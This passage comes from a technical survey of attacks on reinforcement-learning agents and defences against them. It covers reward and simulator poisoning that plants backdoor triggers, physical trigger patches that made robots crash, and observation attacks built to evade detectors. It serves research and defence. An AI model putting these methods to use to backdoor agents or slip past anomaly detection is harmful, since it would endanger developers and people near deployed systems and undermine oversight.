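Once the agent adds the discounted value of the state it reached, $\gamma V(\delta(s'))$, the total is $R + \gamma V(s')$, the same as if no trigger had appeared. Every untriggered state therefore has the same value as in the clean task.

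On the fast route above, the intermediate state is worth 0.95 without the trigger and 1 with it. The attacker lowers the reward for entering the triggered version by 0.95 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.0475. Entering it is then worth −0.0475 + 0.95 = 0.9025, the same as entering the clean version, and the fast route is again better.

Together, these two results imply that a policy is optimal in the poisoned task only if it always takes the target action in triggered states and plays optimally in all others. So an agent that learns the poisoned task perfectly does exactly what the attacker wants. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker knows the agent's value for every state. It also covers only the optimal policy, which a neural network trained for a limited time may not find.

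In practice the attacker doesn't know these values. After an episode ends, SleeperNets estimates the value of each state from the rewards that followed it, then edits a random sample of the steps.

### Results in six tasks

Rathbun and colleagues compared SleeperNets with TrojDRL and with BadRL, a 2023 attack that poisons only the states where the target action would do the most harm. Each cell below shows the attack success rate, followed by the victim's return as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

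| Task | Poisoning budget | SleeperNets | TrojDRL | BadRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 97.7% | 99.3% / 84.4% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 100% / 100% | 98.4% / 100% | 47.2% / 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 100% / 100% | 97.5% / 100% | 38.8% / 100% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 100% / 97.0% | 73.0% / 26.6% | 44.1% / 98.1% |
| Robot car among obstacles | 0.5% | 100% / 96.5% | 86.7% / 81.3% | 70.6% / 83.6% |
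| Merging on a highway | 0.5% | 100% / 99.0% | 57.2% / 91.4% | 0.2% / 100% |

In the highway task, BadRL left the victim's return intact because it had barely implanted a backdoor. In car racing, TrojDRL had a fairly high success rate, but the victim lost almost three quarters of its return, so any developer would have discarded the agent. Fixed rewards worked well enough in the two Atari games, where earlier attacks had been tested, but were much less reliable in the driving tasks.

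The best evidence for the theory comes from car racing. When Rathbun and colleagues left out the term that subtracts future value in triggered states, SleeperNets succeeded about 23% of the time. With the full term, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, depending on the size of the reward.

The comparison favours SleeperNets somewhat. SleeperNets was tried with six settings and the other two attacks with two each. Every figure is the best result from those settings and averages only three training runs. To give all three attacks similar access, Rathbun and colleagues also removed TrojDRL's ability to replace actions and BadRL's method for optimising the trigger. BadRL still needed a Q-network trained on the victim's task to choose which states to poison. On the highway task, so few states qualified that it poisoned almost none.

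The budget was below 0.05% in three of the six tasks. SleeperNets also pauses poisoning while its success rate is at 100%, which reduced the actual poisoning rate to 0.001% in Breakout and 0.0006% in Bitcoin trading. These percentages measure the share of observations altered, not the size of the false rewards, which has no upper limit. For each altered observation, the attack alters a second reward, on the step before. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who looks for outlying rewards might notice the attack.

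A trigger can have a 100% success rate and still not always cause harm. To measure the success rate, Rathbun and colleagues recorded a normal episode, added the trigger to every observation and checked which action the agent preferred. In Bitcoin trading, the target action was to bet everything on the price falling, but an agent that saw the trigger once could reverse the trade the next day.

### What the attacker has to control

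TrojDRL and BadRL alter each step as it happens, before the episode's outcome is known. SleeperNets edits completed episodes, and in 2024 Rathbun and colleagues argued that this requires no more access than the other two attacks. But Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), three of whom also worked on the 2024 paper, write in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that editing stored experience often requires malware that can reach the training machine's memory.

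Adversarial Inception, a 2025 attack from the same group, addresses a different limitation, which is that rewards must stay within bounds. It too works on completed episodes. It uses the rewards to identify which actions led to high returns, then manipulates both the actions and the rewards.

All of these attacks need access to the victim's rewards, which many developers compute outside the simulator, in their own code. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues therefore consider an attacker who writes and releases the simulator. Their attack, Daze, neither reads nor changes a reward. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to what the agent observes. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and lets the agent choose again from the same state, without penalty. If the agent does anything else, the simulator ignores its choices for a while and carries out random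 actions instead. The victim's own reward function then penalises the agent for the poor results.

Suppose the sticker appears at the crossing while a car is coming. If the agent chooses to go, the simulator shows it the same crossing without the sticker, where it waits and earns 0. If it chooses to wait, the simulator picks between going and waiting at random, which earns −5 on average. The agent learns to choose "go" when it sees the sticker, even if it can also see the car, and on a real road that choice would be carried out.

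Rathbun, Lin and colleagues prove that an optimal policy under Daze always takes the target action when triggered and is also optimal in the clean task. They assume that acting at random is never the best policy, which holds for almost any task worth training an agent for.

Rathbun, Lin and colleagues tested Daze on three simulated robots with continuous movements, adding the trigger to 1% of steps. They counted an attack as successful if every component of the movement came within 0.2 of the target. Daze succeeded in 92% to 99% of cases, and the victims' clean returns stayed close to normal. TrojDRL succeeded in 20% to 66% of cases and SleeperNets in at most 8%, but the researchers had to adapt both to continuous movements and suggest that better adaptations may exist. In four Atari games, at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Daze succeeded 97.6% to 99.9% of the time, slightly below the 100% that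 SleeperNets reached with full access to the rewards.

Attackers may not need the training run. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) describes two attacks that Vyas and colleagues published in 2025. TrojanentRL hides the backdoor in the rollout buffer, the software component that holds the agent's recent experience. InfrectroRL directly changes the weights of a finished network and uses no data. A developer who downloads a policy altered in this way could inspect every record of its training and find nothing wrong. InfrectroRL also doesn't fit NIST's description of backdoors as attacks that need control of the training data.

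### Triggers in the physical world

In simulation, the trigger can be an exact pattern of pixels or an extra number in the input, but a physical trigger, like paint on a road, looks slightly different in each camera image. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues transferred policies poisoned by Daze to two real robots, a wheeled TurtleBot2 and a Fetch robot that carried a ball to a table. With the trigger in view, the TurtleBot2 accelerated into another robot at an intersection, and the Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. The success rates they report for these tasks, 92% and 93%, come from simulation. For the real robots, they provide only videos and the speeds recorded in two runs.

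*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates on a real TurtleBot3 robot, which used a camera and a laser scanner that measures distances to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A printed patch on the floor changes the camera image but not the laser readings, so the policy receives the same patch with different laser readings each time.

Their attack, DGBA, trains the victim on a family of patches. An image generator produces a new patch for each poisoned step, and the attacker varies its size, brightness and contrast and sometimes covers part of it. The attacker also concentrates on the 5% of steps with the largest advantage, positive or negative, since these influence learning most. The victims learned in a simulator with PPO or TRPO, two standard algorithms, and were tested on the physical robot.

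| Attack | PPO: reached the goal, no patch | PPO: target behaviour, with patch | TRPO: reached the goal, no patch | TRPO: target behaviour, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – | 93.4% | – |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% | 82.5% | 43.9% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% | 88.2% | 46.5% |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% | 87.9% | 11.9% |
| DGBA | 89.1% | 83.5% | 90.7% | 76.3% |

SleeperNets fell from 100% in simulation to 21.3%. DGBA fell from 83.5% to 43.4% when a single fixed patch replaced the generated ones, and to 56.7% without the variations in appearance. Varying the trigger during training evidently matters a great deal when an agent has to recognize it through a camera.

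DGBA is harder to compare with the earlier attacks because it requires more control than its stated threat model allows. Huang, Ye and colleagues describe an attacker who can only add triggers to a small share of the training images. But their training procedure follows each ordinary update with a separate one that pushes the policy directly towards the target behaviour. Only someone who runs the training could do that, and they wouldn't need to use rewards to influence the policy.

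They also don't report how often the unpoisoned robot showed the target behaviour in front of the patch. One of the four targets was driving straight ahead, which a normal robot does much of the time, so some of the successes may not be due to a backdoor.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

A defender can't find the trigger by trying every possibility. Even in a known position, a 3 × 3 greyscale patch with 256 possible shades per pixel has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ versions.

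Some defences examine activity inside the network. Activation clustering, which comes from image classification, assumes that a backdoored network picks the target action for different reasons on clean and triggered inputs. The defender takes the inputs that led to a given action, records the activations of the network's last layer and sorts them into two groups. If the assumption holds, one group comes from the triggered inputs.

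Kiourti and colleagues tried this on their Breakout agent and it failed. In normal play, the agent already chose the target action for two different reasons, so the clean frames formed two groups on their own, and the few triggered frames were mixed in with them. Raising the share of triggered frames to 10% still left them hidden inside one of the clean groups. Sorting into three groups did separate them, but only somebody who already knew which frames carried the trigger could have known to use three.

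A related method deletes training examples with unusual activations and retrains the network on the rest. This works for a classifier, which trains on a fixed set of labelled pictures. A reinforcement-learning agent would have to collect new experience from its environment, which may be the source of the poisoning.

Other defences try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, also built for classifiers, looks for a small patch that makes the network give the same answer whatever else is in the image. On the targeted Breakout agent, it recovered a patch close to the real one. It found nothing useful on the agent with the untargeted backdoor, whose trigger leads to many different actions. PolicyCleanse, from 2023, deals with triggers made of an opponent's moves. It trains a second agent to make the victim fail, then retrains the victim against the moves that agent finds.

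Chen and colleagues compare what defences against backdoors require. Provable Defense (2022) filters each observation to keep only components found in clean data. BIRD (2023) suppresses the neurons that respond to the trigger, and SHINE (2024) reconstructs the trigger patch and retrains the policy to ignore it.

| Defence | Needs the network's weights | Needs clean data | Retrains the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
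| Neural Cleanse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provable Defense | No | Yes | No |
| BIRD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PolicyCleanse | Yes | No | Yes |
| SHINE | Yes | No | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | No | No | No |

Plan2Cleanse, their own defence, treats the search for a trigger as a planning problem. The defender needs a simulator and permission to query the victim. A tree search tries out sequences of opponent's moves, or positions for a patch, and scores each one by how much reward the victim loses:

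$$\max_{a_{1:T}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} r_t\Big]$$

Here $a_{1:T}$ is the candidate trigger and $r_t$ is the victim's reward. The search mostly tries candidates close to those that have already hurt the victim's performance, and the defender replays the most damaging ones to confirm that they reliably make the victim fail.

After deployment, the defence compares the opponent's moves with the triggers it has found. When they match one, it simulates several possible responses a short way ahead and replaces the victim's action with the best of them. Otherwise the victim acts as usual, and its weights never change.

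In a contest between simulated humanoids, Plan2Cleanse found triggers with over 99% success, but its replanning raised the triggered victim's win rate only from 35% to 53%, so undoing a trigger's effect is evidently harder than finding the trigger. In a simulated mobile-phone network with hard-to-find triggers, its detection rate was more than 61 percentage points higher than that of earlier methods.

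Chen and colleagues count a sequence as a trigger if it causes low returns, whether or not an attacker planted it. By that standard, the behavior of the opponent that won by lying on the ground in the 2019 experiments would also be a trigger, although nobody had tampered with the victims' training. The difference may not matter to a defender who only wants to prevent failures, but it matters to one who needs to know whether a supplier is dishonest. The search would also miss a backdoor that doesn't reduce reward, such as one that makes a delivery robot drive past a certain shop. Chen and colleagues concede that it may also miss rare triggers.

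### Testing a defence fairly

In a fair test, the defender shouldn't know the trigger, the target action or which training steps the attacker poisoned. The three-group result on Breakout shows how easily such knowledge gets into a test. The defender also shouldn't know whether there is a backdoor, so the test has to include clean agents. Suppose a detector catches 99% of backdoored agents and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If one downloaded agent in 100 has a backdoor, out of 10,000 agents the detector flags 99 backdoored ones and 495 clean ones, so five of every six alarms are false.

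After removing a backdoor, the defender has to measure both the agent's response to the original trigger and its return when the trigger is absent, because retraining that destroys the agent's ability to do its task would also stop it from taking the target action.

The attack should also be adaptive, meaning that the attacker may choose a different trigger and poison a new victim. Detecting a checkerboard in the corner of an Atari screen shows only that a defence works against an attacker who did not try to hide the trigger. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which attackers easily defeated both BIRD and observation filtering by using triggers designed to evade them.

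Clean data is the hardest condition to meet. Many defences compare suspicious inputs with data the defender trusts, which researchers can supply in published tests. The victim of a malicious simulator has no such data, because every observation it could collect comes from the attacker's software. Daze's random actions and odd observations also resemble domain randomisation, a common technique in which developers vary a simulator so that the agent works better in the real world. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues know of no defence that applies directly to this attack. For now they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code developers can check for malicious behaviour, although they warn that such checks can miss it.

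## Defences against altered observations and how they are tested (from 2020)

Researchers first tried to protect agents from the observation attacks of 2017 with adversarial training, a method from image classification in which the victim trains on attacked inputs to learn to withstand them. It worked poorly. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, Behzadan and Munir raised a DQN's score under attack from −21 to only −5. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) modelled the problem mathematically and derived a defence from the model.

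### A model of false observations

The state-adversarial Markov decision process adds to an ordinary Markov decision process a set $B(s)$ of observations that the attacker may show the victim in place of the true state $s$. For a robot, $B(s)$ usually contains every observation in which each sensor reading is within $\epsilon$ of its true value. At each step the attacker picks an observation $\hat s$ from $B(s)$ and the victim chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \hat s)$, but the environment still transitions from $s$.

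The partially observable model also hides the true state, but its observations follow fixed probabilities, so it can't describe an attacker who picks the worst one. In the new model, the value of a fixed policy under the strongest attack satisfies

$$\tilde V_\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V_\pi(s')\big]$$

In the equation, the false observation appears only as the policy's input, while the transition and the reward depend on the true state. A tester can start from any guess for the values and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge to the victim's true worst-case return. This is practical only for small tables of states.

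Finding the best defence is harder than evaluating one. Suppose the attacker can show either reading at the invented crossing. The victim goes with probability $g_1$ when the reading is "clear" and $g_2$ when it is "car". The attacker always shows the reading that hurts the victim more, so the victim receives $\min(g_1, g_2)$ at a clear crossing and $-10 \max(g_1, g_2)$ when a car is present. Always going is best when the crossing is clear and always waiting is best when a car is present, so no policy is best in both cases.

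Zhang and colleagues prove that such conflicts can leave a problem with no policy that is best in every state, if policies may use only the current observation. Their three-state example also contains random policies that no deterministic policy can match, which never happens in an ordinary Markov decision process. A developer who knows how often an episode starts in each state can still compare policies by their average worst-case return.

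### Penalising changes of action

An attacker gains little from a false observation if the victim would have acted in much the same way on the true one. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound,

$$\max_s \big[V_\pi(s) - \tilde V_\pi(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)$$

where $D_{TV}$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two observations lead the victim to give to any set of actions. The constant $\alpha$ depends on the discount factor and the largest possible reward $R_{\max}$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found an error in it and derived a version for average return with the constant $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

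For $\gamma = 0.99$ the corrected constant is 20,000 times $R_{\max}$, about 1% more than the original. Two discounted returns can differ by at most 200 times $R_{\max}$, so the bound is informative only if the action probabilities change by less than 0.01. The bound explains why a penalty on changes of action should help, but it doesn't guarantee a useful level of performance.

To apply the penalty during training, the algorithm takes each sampled state, searches the allowed set for the observation that changes the victim's action most, and adds the size of that change to the loss. The measure of change depends on the algorithm. For PPO it is the squared shift in the average action, divided by the action's variance. A DQN is penalised only if another action comes close to overtaking its preferred one:

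$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q(\hat s, a) - Q(\hat s, a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}$$

Here $a^*$ is the preferred action on the true observation and $c$ is a small positive number. Once the preferred action leads by at least $c$ everywhere in the allowed set, the penalty has no further effect on training.

With PPO, the change in action is zero at the true observation, which is its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero. An ordinary gradient search that starts at that point never moves. One solution is to add random noise to the search steps. Another is convex relaxation, which replaces each non-linear unit in the network with simpler bounds that are certain to contain its output. This gives an upper limit on the change in action across all allowed observations, and training then lowers that limit.

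Zhang and colleagues tested DQN agents on Atari games with pixel changes of at most 1/255, one brightness level in an ordinary image. The attack took ten gradient steps per frame rather than one. In Pong, an ordinary agent's score fell from 21 to −21 under attack. An agent trained with half of its frames under attack scored 10.1 without an attack and −21 with one, so this training halved its normal score and gave no protection. An agent trained with the penalty scored 21 in both cases. The penalty gave only partial protection in harder games. In Road Runner, the score of one agent trained with it fell from 34,032 to 20,402 under attack.

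For simulated robots, the penalty sometimes also raised the return without an attack. A humanoid trained with ordinary PPO earned 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the worst of five attacks, while one trained with the penalty earned 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the worst. The one-legged Hopper remained fragile even with the penalty, falling from 3,704 to 1,224 under attack.

### An attacker that learns

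Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, built a stronger attack by holding the victim's policy fixed, as Gleave and colleagues had done with opponents in a shared environment. The strongest attack is then the solution of an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the attacker's action is the false observation, its reward is the negative of the victim's reward, and its transition function is

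$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

In this attack, now known as SA-RL, the attacker outputs a change to each sensor reading, clipped to the budget, and needs no gradients from the victim.

The table shows average returns for two four-legged Ant robots, one trained with ordinary PPO and the other with the penalty. The budget is the same in every row.

| Attack | Ordinary agent | Agent trained with the penalty |
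|---|---|---|
| None | 5,687 | 4,292 |
| Random noise | 5,261 | 4,986 |
| Gradient of the victim's value estimate | 4,934 | 4,805 |
| Snooping attack (2019) | 3,668 | 4,079 |
| Maximal action difference (2020) | 1,759 | 4,662 |
| Robust Sarsa (2020) | 268 | 3,412 |
| Learned attacker (SA-RL) | −872 | 2,511 |

Testing with the gradient attack alone would have understated how vulnerable both agents were. That attack reduced the ordinary agent's return by 13%, while the learned attacker made the agent walk backwards. The penalised agent did slightly better under the gradient attack than with no attack, but it lost 41% of its return under the learned attacker.

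The gradient attack is weak partly because it relies on PPO's value network, which estimates how good a state is. Lowering that estimate finds an observation that looks like a bad situation, but it may not make the victim do something harmful in its real situation. The maximal action difference attack doesn't use the value network and instead finds the observation that most changes the victim's action, whether or not the new action is worse. Robust Sarsa uses the victim's behaviour to train a separate estimate of how good each action is, with an extra term that keeps the estimate smooth so that its gradient is reliable. But it still picks each false observation separately. The learned attacker optimises over the whole episode, so it can accept a small loss now to cause a fall later.

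A victim can also be vulnerable without any fault in its neural network. Zhang and colleagues built a small grid with a goal and several traps, and computed the victim's best policy exactly, as a table. The attacker repeatedly sent the victim into a trap by making its position appear one cell away from the true one. Smoothing a network could not have prevented this, since the policy didn't use one.

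### Training against the learned attacker

The obvious defence is alternating training, in which each round trains the victim against a fixed attacker and then trains the attacker against the updated victim.

When the attacker is fixed, the victim's problem is partially observable, because the victim sees altered observations instead of the true state. The best policy for such a problem generally needs memory. On the grid, a solver found a controller with eight memory states that earned almost the full reward despite the attack. The controller could compare where it seemed to be with where its own moves should have taken it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also gave the victim a recurrent network in their alternating training.

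Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the worst of the six attacks. Walker2d and HalfCheetah are simulated two-legged robots.

| Defence | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
| Training on gradient attacks | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Penalty | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
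| Alternating training | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternating training with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| Alternating training with memory and penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Under the worst attack, two of the four robots did worse after training on gradient attacks than with no defence. Memory without alternating training also helped little, and an Ant with a recurrent network and ordinary training still fell to a reward of −513. Combining alternating training, memory and the penalty gave the best results, which suggests that each addresses a different weakness. The penalty makes the network less sensitive to small changes, while the learned attacker exposes bad decisions that remain even when the network is smooth.

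Training runs vary a great deal, so Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with each method, attacked them all and reported the one with the median robustness. A developer who trained one agent could expect roughly this robustness, which the best of the 21 would have overstated.

### How many attackers a test needs

Learned attacks depend on settings such as the learning rate, and a badly configured attacker makes the victim look robust. To address this, Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each combination of defence and robot in 2026. They used 432 versions of Robust Sarsa, 600 of SA-RL and 1,296 of PA-AD, another attack that trains its attacker by reinforcement learning. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216 attackers. Andam and colleagues trained each attacker against the victim it would face, and the headline result for a defence was its lowest return across the three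 families. Testing one defence on one robot took about 1,382 hours of processor time.

Andam and colleagues compare three existing methods and some combinations of them. The first is the penalty on changes of action. The second, Radial (2021), trains the victim to do well under the worst outputs that convex relaxation allows. The third, WocaR-RL (2022), favours actions whose worst-case value is high. Andam and colleagues also prove bounds on the loss under attack for Radial and WocaR-RL. Both bounds contain the penalty as an extra term, which helps to explain why adding the penalty makes these two methods more robust.

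They also proposed RaC, a group of methods for setting the weight of the penalty during training. Developers normally choose this weight by trial and error and keep it fixed. With RaC, the developer instead states a condition, such as that an attack may remove at most 20% of the return. Training raises the weight whenever an estimated bound on the loss of return breaks the condition and lowers it otherwise. RaC-SA uses the bound from the original penalty, and RaC-Radial uses the one derived for Radial. RaC-Mono requires that the worst-case return not fall from one update to the next.

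These are the returns for some of the Walker2d agents.

| Defence | No attack | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | 6,129 | 803 | 401 | 591 |
| WocaR-RL | 6,403 | 185 | 257 | 284 |
| WocaR-RL with penalty | 4,800 | 4,444 | 4,470 | 4,466 |
| RaC-Mono | 4,434 | 2,667 | 3,108 | 1,603 |
| RaC-SA | 5,763 | 4,858 | 3,866 | 4,339 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,585 | 4,849 | 4,845 | 4,644 |

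No single attack would have been enough to test these defences. Across the eight defences and three robots, Robust Sarsa was the most damaging attack in 13 cases, SA-RL in eight and PA-AD in three. Testing with Robust Sarsa alone would have given RaC-Mono a score of 2,667 on Walker2d instead of 1,603, and testing with PA-AD alone would have missed almost 500 points of RaC-SA's loss.

Agents trained with the same kind of penalty can differ widely in robustness. In 2021, a penalised Walker2d agent scored 2,908 under the worst attack. The 2026 agent, trained with the same kind of penalty and attacked with the same budget, scored 401. It walked faster when not attacked, scoring 6,129 against 4,487, so it may have traded robustness for speed. It also faced many more attackers.

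Andam and colleagues discarded agents that did badly against 40 preliminary attackers, ran the full test on the rest and reported the best one. This favours the defences, because the figures show what each method can achieve rather than what it usually does. Training with RaC aims to meet its condition but doesn't guarantee it, because it replaces some constants with estimates and drops some terms of the bound. On Hopper, RaC-Radial was trained with a tolerance of 20%, but its return fell by 43% under attack, from 2,617 to 1,487. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the tolerance applies to discounted returns during training, but developers shouldn't treat it as a guaranteed limit on losses under attack.

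### What certificates guarantee

A tester can train many attackers and still miss a stronger one. A certificate addresses this with a proof that covers every attack within a budget.

The simplest certificates concern single actions. Convex relaxation can show that no allowed observation would change a DQN's choice on a given frame. Failing to prove this doesn't mean an attack exists. One of the penalised Pong agents scored the full 21 under attack, although the tool couldn't certify any of its actions. CARRL, from 2020, uses similar bounds while the agent is running. It computes the lowest value each action could have, given that the true state is near the observation, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest.

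Certifying the return of a whole episode usually involves smoothing. The agent adds random noise to every observation before acting, so that a true observation and a slightly false one often look the same to it. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attacker shifts one observation by a distance of at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the noisy versions is at most

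$$2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take an invented task with returns between 0 and 1, in which the smoothed agent averages 0.9. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the distance is 0.68, so the attack can't push the average below 0.22. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ the distance is 0.95 and the guarantee disappears. More noise would extend it, but the agent would also play worse when nobody attacks.

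Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend this kind of certificate to developers who care about bad episodes as well as the average. Their measure of performance is

$$\frac{1}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big], \qquad \beta < 0$$

With $\beta = -0.4$, a policy that always earns 5 gets a score of 5, while one that earns 10 or 0 with equal probability gets only 1.7. The method samples episodes without an attack, then solves a convex optimisation problem to find the worst score compatible with a limited shift in the agent's observations. The resulting lower bound holds with 99% confidence rather than certainty because it is estimated from samples.

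In the games Lunar Lander and CartPole, agents trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds than agents trained on average return, especially for larger budgets, but too much caution reversed the effect. A machine-maintenance problem showed why. A cautious agent repairs the machine early, so it usually makes the same decision even if the reading is somewhat wrong. An over-cautious agent repairs the machine so often that the cost of the repairs outweighs their benefit.

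The guarantee applies to the smoothed agent, not the original one. Its budget covers the whole episode, whereas SA-RL may use its full budget at every step. A total Euclidean budget of 0.1, spread evenly over 1,000 steps, leaves about 0.003 per step. Li and colleagues also assume that the attacker alters only the first observation. They argue that an early error affects everything that follows, but that doesn't prove that altering the first observation is always the attacker's best plan. For example, hiding another driver from an agent that controls a car matters most when the car reaches a crossing.

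### Attacks limited by detectability

The defences so far assume that a realistic attack makes only small changes. The original reason for the limit was that people shouldn't notice the attack, but size is a poor measure of what people or software will notice. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replaced it with statistical detectability. Let $\rho$ be the distribution of the observations and actions the victim experiences without an attack, and $\rho_\nu$ the distribution under attacker $\nu$. The attacker minimises the victim's return subject to

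$$KL(\rho \,\|\, \rho_\nu) \le \epsilon$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence limits how well any statistical test can tell the two distributions apart. If it is zero, no test on the victim's experience does better than guessing. To keep it small, the attacker has to remember what it has already shown the victim and keep later observations consistent with that.

At the crossing, an attacker that doesn't have to stay undetected reverses every reading and lowers the average of the victim that looks first to −0.5. The victim would soon notice that 95% of its crossings seemed to have a car. An undetectable attacker must keep that share at 5%, which it can do by hiding every real car and showing a phantom car at one in 19 clear crossings. The victim then averages 0.40.

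Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the victim cannot measure its reward independently after deployment and must infer how well it is doing from observations that the attacker controls. If the victim had a bump sensor that the attacker could not alter, the first collision would expose the attacker.

They tested the idea on four simulated control tasks. Smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% with an attack budget of 0.05, but by only 15% with a budget of 0.2. Alternating training improved it by 10% and 8%. Neither defence helped much against large attacks, but a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3% caught nearly all the ordinary ones. It caught very few illusory attacks of the same size. When the researchers gave an attacker no credit for episodes in which the detector raised an alarm, illusory attacks did the most damage.

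The attack had been tuned to the detector's sensitivity in each task, which is a fair test because a real attacker would do the same if it could. The study with people is weaker evidence. Ten participants watched videos of two of the tasks and judged whether the system behaved as it had in an introductory video. They easily spotted ordinary attacks but flagged illusory ones about as often as normal play. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference between the two.

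### Attacks that change what an image shows

For agents that use cameras, a limit on pixel changes also restricts what an attacker can make the picture show. Even a fairly large change, such as 15/255 per pixel, adds visible speckle to a street scene but leaves the pedestrians where they were. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the best recent defences look strong because they were tested against attacks that couldn't change what the picture showed. Some of these defences clean each image with a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. Such a model can remove speckle from a picture of a pedestrian, but it has nothing to remove if the attacker substitutes a clean picture of an empty crossing.

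Their attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model to make that clean picture. The model learns from normal episodes to generate a plausible next frame from the previous ones. During the attack, two signals steer it, one towards frames that would make the victim choose an action with a low value in the true state, and the other towards frames that an anomaly detector would accept as realistic.

SHIFT has two versions. In a driving simulator, SHIFT-O follows the real history but removes the pedestrians and bicycles from a crossing ahead. SHIFT-I builds a false history in which the car has already passed the crossing. This history is self-consistent but drifts from the truth, so a victim with a second source of information could detect it more easily. Sun and colleagues report that SHIFT reduced returns by more than 50% in various environments and defeated every defence they knew of. Illusory attacks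 have a stricter guarantee about detection but, according to Sun and colleagues, don't scale to images.

The attacker in these tests knows the victim's policy and all its defences, sees the true state at every moment, and replaces the entire image in time for the next decision. This makes SHIFT a demanding test of a defence, but such an attack is less likely on a real road. The experiments with illusory attacks and those on simulated robots also did not use real hardware, where delays and ordinary sensor noise would affect both attacker and defender.

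### Attacks that leave nothing to defend

If an attacker deletes a pedestrian from the only camera image, or hides every car at the crossing, the best achievable return falls too, so the agent's loss of return is weak evidence about the defence. In the model, this happens when two states require different actions but their sets of allowed observations overlap, so the attacker can show the same observation in both.

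Training under such attacks can also produce the trivial policies that Schott and colleagues warn of. If the allowed set at the crossing contains both readings, the penalty on changes of action applies whenever the victim's action depends on the reading.

A tester can avoid this by choosing the strength of the attack according to what the victim can still achieve, instead of fixing a distance in advance. Suppose the attacker at the crossing may hide only half of the cars. A victim that always goes would still average 0.45, but one that trusts its sensor would average 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, halfway between the return with no attack and the return when every car is hidden. The two policies now earn different returns, so training can improve the victim. The strength would have to vary from state to state, because an error that is harmless on an empty road may make a junction impossible to cross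 safely.

Finding the right attack strength requires estimating the best achievable return in each state, which is a hard learning problem.When a victim does well against the scaled attack, this shows only that it can cope with attacks that are possible to survive.

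## Attackers who act in the environment while the victim learns (from 2021)

The opponents described so far faced victims that had finished training, and most of the poisoners tampered with data or rewards. The timing of an attack and the means of carrying it out are separate choices, so an attacker can also act in the environment while the victim is still learning.

Take a variant of the invented crossing in which another car is always approaching. If the victim goes and the other driver slows down, the victim earns 1. If the driver speeds up, they crash and the victim earns −10. Waiting earns 0. Drivers normally slow down, so the victim should go. Consider three attackers:

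- One drives the other car after the victim has finished training, and speeds up. It acts in the environment, but not during training.
- One edits the victim's stored records so that safe crossings look like crashes. It acts during training, but not in the environment.
- One drives the other car while the victim is learning, and speeds up more than one time in eleven. Going then earns less than 0 on average, so the victim learns to wait.

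The driver in the last case is both an opponent and a poisoner, although it never tampers with the victim's data and every reward is genuine. Once the attacker leaves, all drivers slow down again, but a victim whose policy is frozen keeps waiting and earns 0 when it could earn 1.

| When the attacker acts | Through records, rewards or sensors | Through another agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
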